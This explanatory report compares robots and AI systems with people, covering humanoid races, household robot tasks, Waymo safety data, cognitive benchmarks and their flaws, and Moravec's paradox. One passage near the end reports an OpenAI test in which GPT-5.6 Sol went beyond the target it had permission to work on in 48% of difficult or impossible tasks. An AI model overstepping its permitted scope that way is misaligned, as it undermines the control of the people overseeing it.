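About 40% of the robots in the half-marathon navigated on their own, a big advance on 2025, when operators had to guide most robots throughout the race (闫, 2026, *Showcasing Chinese technological speed*). A remotely controlled Honor robot finished first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but a slower robot won the title because the scoring rules favored autonomy. Teams could pick up robots that fell, and BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026) reports that the winner needed help after a collision near the finish.

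These races are good evidence of progress in motors, joints, cooling and balance, but they provide little evidence about dexterity, since running doesn't require handling objects.

### Fourteen tasks, from furniture to the seabed

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed for Epoch AI how well robots do 14 practical tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task, they looked for the best robot of any shape and assessed how reliable, fast and costly it was, and how well it could transfer what it had learned to new objects or places without retraining. They counted only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control. This excludes most industrial robots, which repeat scripted movements or have a person at the controls.

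| Stage | What it means | Tasks at this stage in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
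| Validated in lab | Robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a few places | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and pay their way | Picking varied items in a warehouse; maneuvering underwater |

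Rivière and Denain reviewed existing evidence and ran no trials themselves. Much of that evidence comes from companies' videos and claims, and they inferred that some deployed robots were highly reliable from customers' continued use of them. The stages are therefore informed judgments, and several may be generous.

Robots have advanced further in warehouse picking than in other industrial tasks. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, takes items from storage and stows them at close to human speed, adjusting its grip for a book or a bag of candy. When it can't handle an item, it alerts a person. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%. A robot that picks 5,000 items a day would fail 50 times at 99% and five times at 99.9%. But Vulcan can barely move from its spot, and it works in an area without people that Amazon has arranged to suit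 it.

People can't rearrange the inside of a PC case to suit a robot. Robots have plugged in four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds each, but those connectors were out in the open. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots attach flexible cables to battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. That is impressive if true, because such cables twist and sag, but the sockets are easy to reach. No robot has attempted the full task of connecting several cables in a cramped case and getting the computer to start.

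Assembling furniture also requires using tools, handling varied parts and following a long plan. In the best attempt Rivière and Denain found, a robot at Berkeley holds planks in position while a person drives the screws. The robot works with only one kind of plank, and the last plank has special handles.

Laundry is easier than furniture in that a badly folded towel does no harm. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of them met the quality standard. Clothes are harder to fold than towels. Physical Intelligence reports that its robot succeeds with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of items such as jeans, which take it at least ten times as long as they take a person. The company's robot also folded 50 items it had never handled, in a home it had never been in, which is some of the best evidence that robots can transfer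 skills to new objects and places.

### At home and on the move

Bedrooms are the other household setting with good evidence of transfer. A model that Physical Intelligence trained on data from about 104 homes put away clothes and made beds in other homes, though often not on the first try. Elsewhere in the house, robots had done only parts of jobs. A robot from the company Figure could load plates but not forks into a dishwasher. Tesla's Optimus dropped a trash bag into an outdoor bin but hadn't tied the bag or taken it out of the kitchen. A one-armed robot from Loki Robotics could carry a bag out of a building by elevator but couldn't close the bag. A robot watering plants poured some water onto the leaves. No general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad, and the robots that cooked meat relied on people to cut the ingredients.

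Navigation tolerates much larger errors than handling objects does. A robot can be 10 centimeters off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also involves less contact with objects, so what a robot learns in simulation carries over better to the real world. Autonomous wheelchairs take passengers between floors at Narita Airport near Tokyo, delivery robots carry restaurant meals in Japanese cities, and underwater drones inspect pipes that would otherwise need divers. These robots mostly work in small or mapped areas, and some of the delivery robots get stuck in the road.

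Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people across the tasks in the study. Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But the longer hours only partly make up for the slower speed. A robot that is four times slower than a person does five hours' worth of human work in 20 hours, which is less than one person's eight-hour shift. To match that shift, it could be at most 2.5 times slower. Their point is stronger for homes, where few owners will mind if folding laundry takes all afternoon.

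Some researchers regard transferring skills to new settings as the main bottleneck, and the contrast between warehouses and homes supports this view. A warehouse can keep its shelves and lighting the same for years, while a household robot has to cope with new pans, a different duvet and a dishwasher that is already half full. Few demonstrations test whether robots can handle such changes.

### The Robot Olympics

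In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed 15 household challenges for robots, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five events. The tasks included turning a sock inside out, using a key and washing a greasy pan. He expected the hardest to take a year or more, but the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

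Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company further trained its existing model on each task, mostly with less than nine hours of new data. The robots won gold in three events and silver in two. They could not do the other two gold tasks with their own grippers. One gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only by using a metal tool, which was against the rules.

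The average success rate was 52%. Average progress through a task was 72%, so a robot that failed had often done a fair part of the job first. Success is less likely on long chores, because a robot that does each of ten steps correctly 95% of the time completes all ten without an error only 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). A demonstration video of one success therefore doesn't show that a robot is reliable enough for home use.

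Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the same system fail. Robots do worse in other tests. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports Stanford's finding that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. The two results are compatible because success depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose and how much the robot has practiced them.

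Robotics also lacks a trusted common test. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that testing is expensive because it requires either large simulations or real hardware and someone to reset the scene after each attempt. One ranking relies on volunteers to compare robots, and some teams that signed up as judges didn't finish their comparisons.

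### Stairs, doors and the sense of force

Even walking through a building remains difficult for humanoid robots. In *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Quanta Magazine asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Scott Kuindersma, until recently of Boston Dynamics, whether their companies' humanoids could handle any given staircase or doorway. Hurst said, "Not reliably," and Kuindersma didn't think the problem was totally solved.

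Several of the roboticists in the article think robots need better control of force. Engineers have known for more than 40 years how to make a robot arm press gently. To have it write on a whiteboard, they program it to behave as if it were held by springs that are soft toward the board and stiff along it. This works if they know the arm, the board and the task in detail. The learned systems that replaced such programs mostly control position, and they regulate force only indirectly.

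Holson had assumed that spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots do it without one. Cameras on their wrists show the knife bending and the bread giving way, and the model can infer the pressure from that. Touch sensors cost far more than cameras and are much less durable, so it makes sense to rely on vision as much as possible.

The low speeds suggest that vision has not fully replaced touch. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT compares the problem to moving a chair with a car, which a driver can do safely by going very slowly. Heavy, stiff robot arms avoid damage the same way. If he is right, engineers can't simply speed up today's robots to human pace, because small position errors would then cause large force errors. Kuindersma grants that many useful tasks don't need force control, but thinks a generally useful robot needs it.

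### Robot foundation models and their missing data

Nearly all the recent progress in handling objects comes from robot foundation models. These are neural networks that engineers train on large and varied data, then usually adapt to a particular task with a smaller set of examples. The best-known kind, the vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and an instruction in words and puts out movement commands. Some companies instead start from models that generate video, or from huge numbers of simulated robots.

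There is good evidence that the broad training helps. The Toyota Research Institute compared an adapted foundation model with models trained for single tasks, in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. Rivière and Denain report that the adapted model did at least as well on nearly all tasks. When Physical Intelligence tried its Olympic tasks with an ordinary vision-language model that had no broad training on robots, that model completed none of them and averaged 9% progress, compared with 72% for the broadly trained model.

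Training data for robots is hard to get. Developers of language models could collect text that people had already written, but hardly anyone has written down how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan. People do it without thinking (evolution is one common explanation) and couldn't describe it fully if they tried. Video shows the movement but not the forces. So someone usually operates the robot by remote control, repeating the same task hundreds of times while the robot records what happens.

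Data recorded on one robot may be of little use to another with a different body. To address this, Google, Berkeley and 32 other laboratories pooled data on about 500 tasks from many kinds of robot (Popular Science, *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks*, 2024). Holson estimates that each step toward generality takes about ten times as much data. By that estimate, a skill that takes nine hours of recording on one table would take 900 hours after two such steps.

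Roboticists disagree about the remedy. Russ Tedrake of MIT wants to collect far more data. Frank Park, who wrote a standard textbook on robotics, calls the vision-language-action design "just all wrong" and wants models built to learn force and acceleration from the start. The evidence so far favors Tedrake's approach, since more data has kept producing new skills, but it is still unclear whether that approach can produce a robot that handles anything at human speed.

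Tedrake also points out that today's robots are very capable when a person operates them remotely. This suggests that control is a bigger problem than hardware, though not the only one, as the shirt sleeve showed. It also gives some support to the argument that an AI able to do any remote job could operate robots, because operating a robot remotely is a remote job.

Current language models are not yet good at supervising robots. When Anthropic tested them on robot arms, they did far better by supervising a vision-language-action model than by controlling the arm directly. But even the best supervisors usually got slightly worse results than the robot model did alone. The strongest language models did help on tasks that the robot model could not do by itself, and newer ones are better at noticing when a movement is about to fail. Skill at desk work helps much more with planning and checking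 physical work than with the movements themselves.

### Robots with jobs

Remote control is useful for collecting data, but it can make a demonstration misleading. At a Tesla event in 2024, Optimus robots mixed drinks and chatted with guests while nearby Tesla employees operated them. Understanding AI notes that some of the most impressive humanoid demonstrations are remotely controlled. It quotes Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, as saying that people, himself included, are poor judges of what is impressive in robotics. Picking up a can of Coke may be harder for a robot than acrobatics, which are hard for people.

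Hours of paid work are better evidence of what robots can do. According to IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* (2026), a humanoid from the Chinese company AgiBot worked on an electronics production line for 140 hours without a break, with a 99.9% success rate. Agility's humanoid, Digit, has operated for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. These appear to be the companies' own figures. At 2,000 hours a year, Digit's total equals about 32 years of full-time work by one person, which is a lot for a new machine but very little compared with the work people do in factories.

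Manufacturers are now shipping humanoid robots by the thousand, but shipping a robot doesn't prove that it can do a job. Techstrong's *Bodies Brains LINKED* (2026) concludes that the industry is "scaling bodies faster than it is proving autonomous labor".

### Driverless cars

Driving is the clearest example of a skilled physical task that machines now do commercially in places that weren't designed for them. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs about 4,000 driverless taxis in American cities. In California alone, they completed more than 1.5 million rides in September 2026, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

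The best independent comparison with human drivers is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that car insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies must report even minor scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the researchers counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Counting all crashes, they had 76% fewer in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

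Waymo publishes more recent figures, covering 271 million miles to June 2026. It counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. The close match with the independent result makes the company's figure more credible. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) points out that fatal crashes are still too rare for a separate comparison. At the American average of roughly one death per 100 million miles, that distance would produce only about three deaths.

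Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who object that the comparison sets Waymo's new cars, full of expensive sensors, beside a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. The comparison is right for judging road safety, because those are the drivers Waymo would replace, but it is a less fair test of ability, because it doesn't show that the software drives better than a sober, attentive person in an equally modern car.

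The cars also get some human help. Waymo's safety chief told a congressional hearing that remote staff, some of them in the Philippines, "provide guidance" but do not drive. Tangermann explains in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* that they can choose a lane or propose a path when the software prompts them. This is much less than remote control, but a company still needs people on call to run the service.

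In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Some had entered closed freeway lanes, a problem that had already led to a recall earlier in the year, and some had failed to stay stopped when a police officer signaled by hand. Waymo's published safety comparison leaves out freeways, so its good results don't cover how the cars perform there. Both faults arose when people had temporarily changed the rules of the road, by closing a lane or signaling by hand, and most human drivers can follow such changes without having practiced them.

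## How AI systems score against people on cognitive tests

Roboticists lack a common test that they trust, but there are many tests of cognition. Psychologists have tested people for more than a century, and AI researchers keep publishing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. AI systems now beat most people on many of these tests and beat experts on some. How strongly these results suggest that AI matches human cognition depends on what each test measures and which people took it.

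### Ten abilities and a total

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published in October 2025, is the most systematic attempt to give machines the tests that psychologists give people. The ten abilities it tests come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Psychologists built this theory using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at recalling digits are usually good at recalling words too, the two tests probably measure one underlying ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the resulting hierarchy, which has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as short-term memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

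Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. A grader gives the system tasks for each narrower skill and awards a few points at a time.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
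| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the chips in a can are moldy | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
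| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after it has turned | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with the gains spread across seven abilities. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change. Both models scored retrieval points for producing ideas fluently, but none for avoiding invented facts. GPT-5 also scored zero on adaptation, a small part of the reasoning score. In one test of adaptation, people sort cards by an unstated rule, which they must infer from the tester's "right" or "wrong".

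The ten abilities leave out smell, touch, the sense of one's own position and movement, physical coordination and speed of movement, all of which CHC theory covers. The closest test measures how quickly the system can move a mouse pointer. The ten abilities also leave out specialist know-how. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that would make human labor obsolete.

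AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* describes GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI", which reads a lot into an average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. It replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here the x's are the ten scores, each as a fraction of its maximum. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. Lower values of p give more weight to the weak scores. At p = ½, GPT-5 gets 49%, and its overall score approaches zero as p does, because it scored zero on memory storage. Combining the results over a range of p gives GPT-5 about 24%.

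Whether a strength can make up for a weakness depends on the work, so neither 57% nor 24% is the true distance to AGI. A translator with amnesia could still handle short letters, but a manager with amnesia could not manage anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds a strength in the scheme. Its list of abilities comes from a theory older than the dispute about AI, so nobody can quietly trim the list to suit a favored model. But the definition covers breadth across abilities without requiring skills to transfer to novel conditions, and it doesn't specify whether answering prompts is enough to meet it.

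As of August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Several generations of models have appeared since GPT-5, so evidence about them has to come from separate tests of particular abilities.

### Mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level math problems with answers that a program can check. The best model solved about 5% of them when the set came out in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new model of the same name scored 98%. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, according to henry's (2026) report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

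Those problems already had known answers, but in August 2026 OpenAI claimed ten results on problems that nobody had solved. They included new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high-dimensional space and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns when a certain algebra determines the group behind it. Finding all ten would have cost about $2,000 in computation at the company's prices for an earlier model. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote each argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

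A Lean proof rules out most faulty reasoning, but thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* points out that a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians take the problem to mean. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems and failed, so the ten successes are only some of the problems it attempted.

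On October 6, 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors, and a proof remains a claim until someone other than its producer has checked it. The total is also little evidence of how often the model succeeds, because the success rate depends on how many problems it attempted.

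Epoch AI's next test avoids some of these difficulties. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, picked them. Each already has a formal statement in Lean, so nobody can dispute afterwards what the problem was. An AI system must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget, so the number of attempts is known.

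Machines can now solve problems that few people can, provided someone else poses them precisely. The tests don't measure whether machines can judge which problems are worth posing.

### Learning unfamiliar rules

Knowledge helps in mathematics, and language models have a lot of it. The ARC-AGI tests, from a nonprofit called the ARC Prize Foundation, are meant to make knowledge useless. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, a set of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored squares and can press a few keys or click on a square, but isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as solid objects, symmetry and gravity.

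The score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of moves a person typically takes and a is the number the AI system takes. A system that takes twice as many moves as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more because the first level of each game is practically a tutorial.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same private games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the two scores came from different harnesses, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back.

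The standard harness is the same for every company. It lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself, and discards its private reasoning after each move. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves that reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI had argued for both settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games under the standard harness and 38.3% with those settings, which ChatGPT also uses.

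The change of harness mattered more than how long Astra reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. Many news reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness.

For comparing companies' models, 62.7% is the right figure. For comparing Astra with people, 99.9% seems fairer to me to the machine's abilities than

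The 62.7% figure does, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago and the adapter's settings contain nothing about the games. ARC Prize says a future AGI should also manage under the standard conditions.

About ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-3 game, and ARC Prize kept the game if at least two of them finished it, so "humans solve 100%" means that at least two people finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or 42%. The typical number of moves for a level is the median among people who completed it, so it excludes players who got stuck. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

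A forum critic, momom2, calls this "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get the result it wanted. That is harsh, since ARC Prize published the rule and the data, but the measure did make the gap in March look wider than it was. Astra's result is also more impressive because the standard was higher than average human performance. Even 62.7% is above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, and Astra scored it on private games that ARC Prize considers harder than the public ones.

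With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempt. The result would therefore not count as parity under a definition that requires machines to be cheaper than people, as HLMI does.

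Researchers disagree about why other systems do badly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception limits their scores more than planning does. *ARC-AGI-3* reports evidence against this. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from zero to 97.1% when researchers gave it a hand-built harness that didn't change how it saw the grid. On another game, the same harness made no difference.

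### Knowledge, computer work, persuasion and research

Humanity's Last Exam tests knowledge at the edge of many fields. Specialists wrote its roughly 2,500 questions for the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, which released it in 2025. One question requires translating an ancient Palmyrene inscription, and another is about a small bone in hummingbirds. The organizers kept only questions that leading models got wrong, so the first scores were low, below 10%. No single person could answer most of the exam, so a system that did would outperform every individual, but it might not match each specialist in her own field.

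OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a system can operate a computer. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. People scored about 72% on the original OSWorld, but its tasks were different, so Astra's similar score doesn't show that it has reached human level on the new version.

In 2013, Frey and Osborne used persuasion as one of nine traits for judging which jobs were hard to automate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This is stronger evidence than a quiz because the human persuaders were experts and the donors' own money was at stake. However, the study tested persuasion in single encounters, not in lasting relationships.

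Results were very different for open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are a very small sample, and the original authors may have favored their own approach, but the agents failed at a stage that most benchmarks don't test.

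Even among desk tasks, a model can lead in one field and trail in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down by field Epoch AI's index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

Newer models have since arrived, and their order depends on the measure. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index, an independent combination of tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In the last week of that month, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led a ranking based on users' blind votes, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Astra was not in that ranking's overall top ten, while Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, was seventh, so users evidently reward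 something other than skill at unfamiliar games.

### What still lags

A new employee usually gets better at the job over several months. A language model doesn't improve this way, because its developers normally fix its internal settings when training ends. It loses whatever it picks up during a task unless software saves it as text and shows it to the model again. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they break down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

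The ARC-AGI-3 results show how well the workaround can perform and how much the score depends on it. Astra learned the rules of new games, a kind of adaptation for which GPT-5 scored zero a year earlier, but its score fell by more than a third when the harness discarded its reasoning. Most of the games take people only a few minutes, so the results are evidence about memory within a task and don't show that a system can get better at a job over months. Good notes may be enough for many jobs, as they are for some people with poor memories. But long documents are still difficult, and Astra did worse than its predecessor at reasoning across them, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

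Reliability is improving from a low base. In OpenAI's own tests, the rate at which its models invent facts fell from 12.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% with Astra. Artificial Analysis measured a fall from 92% to 51%, so the two must be counting different things, but both rates are high enough that users still need to check the output. On longer tasks, Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business processes with many steps. The second score is below the completion rate an office worker would need to keep a job, although the test's tasks may be harder than ordinary office work.

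Judgment on loosely specified work is harder to measure, because someone has to decide what counts as a good result. Kirgis and colleagues' study is the most direct evidence. Another sign of judgment is whether a system keeps to acceptable methods when nobody has listed them. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. This was a large improvement on one test, but OpenAI soon afterwards abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

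### How tests mislead

An AI system can score higher on a test if its training data included the questions or similar ones. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the earlier versions, used puzzles in which numbers stood for colors, and ARC Prize kept the official test puzzles private. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. Both were correct, but the prompt had mentioned neither colors nor the name of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as a strong sign that the training data contained many such puzzles. A company can improve its model's score without seeing the private puzzles by having a model generate millions of similar ones, checking the answers automatically and training on the successful reasoning. This helps less on ARC-AGI-3, whose private games differ more from the public ones, but outsiders can't check how much of this training any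 company has done.

Answer keys can be wrong as well. In SWE-bench Verified, a system tries to fix 500 real software faults, and tests check whether each fix works. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or a sixth of the whole set, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. An excellent programmer who had never seen the expected fixes could therefore lose up to 16 points for correct work. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so a model with a nearly perfect score may have memorized some of the answers. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

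In June 2026, Epoch AI also addressed errors in 42% of all problems in its own mathematics test, FrontierMath, which left 43 problems in Tier 4. The rise from 5% to 98% therefore compares scores on two slightly different sets of problems, although the corrections alone could not explain a change of that size.

Companies can also choose which result to publish. Live Science reports that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% and the final version gave it as 99.9%. According to the article, two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attribute such shifts to "benchmaxxing", rerunning a test under slightly different conditions to get a better score. Both figures appear in ARC Prize's results, at different levels of reasoning effort. The scores at all six levels are between 96.7% and 99.9%, so the choice makes little difference here, though it would matter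 much more on a test where scores varied widely between settings.

"Better than people" can refer to very different people:

| Test | Result | Who or what sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Ten abilities | GPT-5: 57% | An ideal well-educated adult who has mastered every area |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra: 98% | Mathematicians who wrote the problems |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% | Members of the public who completed the level |
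| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra: 72.6% | OpenAI's previous model, in OpenAI's comparison |
| Raising donations | Nearly three times as effective | Professional canvassers |
| Open-ended research | Two rejections | The original researchers, as judges |

Few adults would get full marks on tests of the ten abilities, which include calculus and the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride. For questions about jobs, the canvassers are a much more useful standard.

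The most serious bias probably comes from choosing tasks that are easy to mark. Benchmark designers need to mark thousands of answers quickly and without dispute, so they prefer problems with one right answer. Developers prefer the same problems for training, because no person has to judge each attempt. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field when they have enough knowledge of it and exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. If so, AI systems improve fastest on the kind of task most common in benchmarks, and their scores overstate progress on everything else. The contrast between 98% on FrontierMath and two rejected research projects fits this explanation, but confirming it would take many more projects.

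### What a superhuman score establishes

A superhuman score on a sound test with fresh questions proves that a machine can do that task under those conditions, which refutes the claim that the task requires a human mind. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in learning a new game in few moves, but they lost it to Astra within six months of the test's release.

Machines that lack one important ability haven't reached parity with people, however many superhuman scores they have elsewhere. Tests can cover only the tasks that somebody thought to include and found a way to mark, and these usually take hours at most. A score of 98% on them therefore doesn't mean that machines can do 98% of cognitive work. Tests also don't usually show whether a system would be affordable, or whether it would notice its own mistakes with nobody checking.

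Low scores also need to be interpreted with caution. GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly three times as high after two settings were changed, and many earlier conclusions about what models can't do may have depended on similar details of the test setup. A failure is stronger evidence of a real limit when it persists across models and test conditions, as the lack of lasting memory has so far.

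## Moravec's paradox and forecasts from the brain's computing power

AI systems now solve research-level math problems, while no robot can reliably clean a kitchen it hasn't seen before. The roboticist Hans Moravec described an early version of this pattern in *Mind Children* (1988), writing that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. AI researchers call this Moravec's paradox, and many use it to guess which abilities machines will acquire next. Moravec also used the idea behind it to estimate when machines would match human intelligence.

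### Old skills and new ones

Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution in a passage quoted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He argued that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of surviving in the world, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Seeing and walking feel easy because everybody is superb at them. Reasoning feels hard because people aren't yet very good at it, and a machine may not need much power to do better.

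Arithmetic is the extreme case. Moravec wrote in *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008) that a person doing a calculation uses hundreds of billions of neurons for minutes, while a few hundred neurons, rewired for the purpose, could do it in milliseconds.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) compares human abilities to a landscape being flooded by growing computer power. Arithmetic and rote memory are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. Moravec expected the flood to cover the peaks by about 2050.

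### Narayanan's objections

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the AI as Normal Technology essay, considers the paradox neither true nor useful. His first objection is that nobody has tested it. Testing it would require plotting, for a fair sample of tasks, how hard each is for people against how hard it is for machines. Researchers instead cite the tasks that interest them and ignore those that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they fit the paradox whether or not it holds for tasks in general.

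Narayanan also denies that reasoning has proved easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs did well where someone could state all the rules but failed elsewhere, because reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which Moravec's followers usually count among the hard things. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning is not a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities it depends on.

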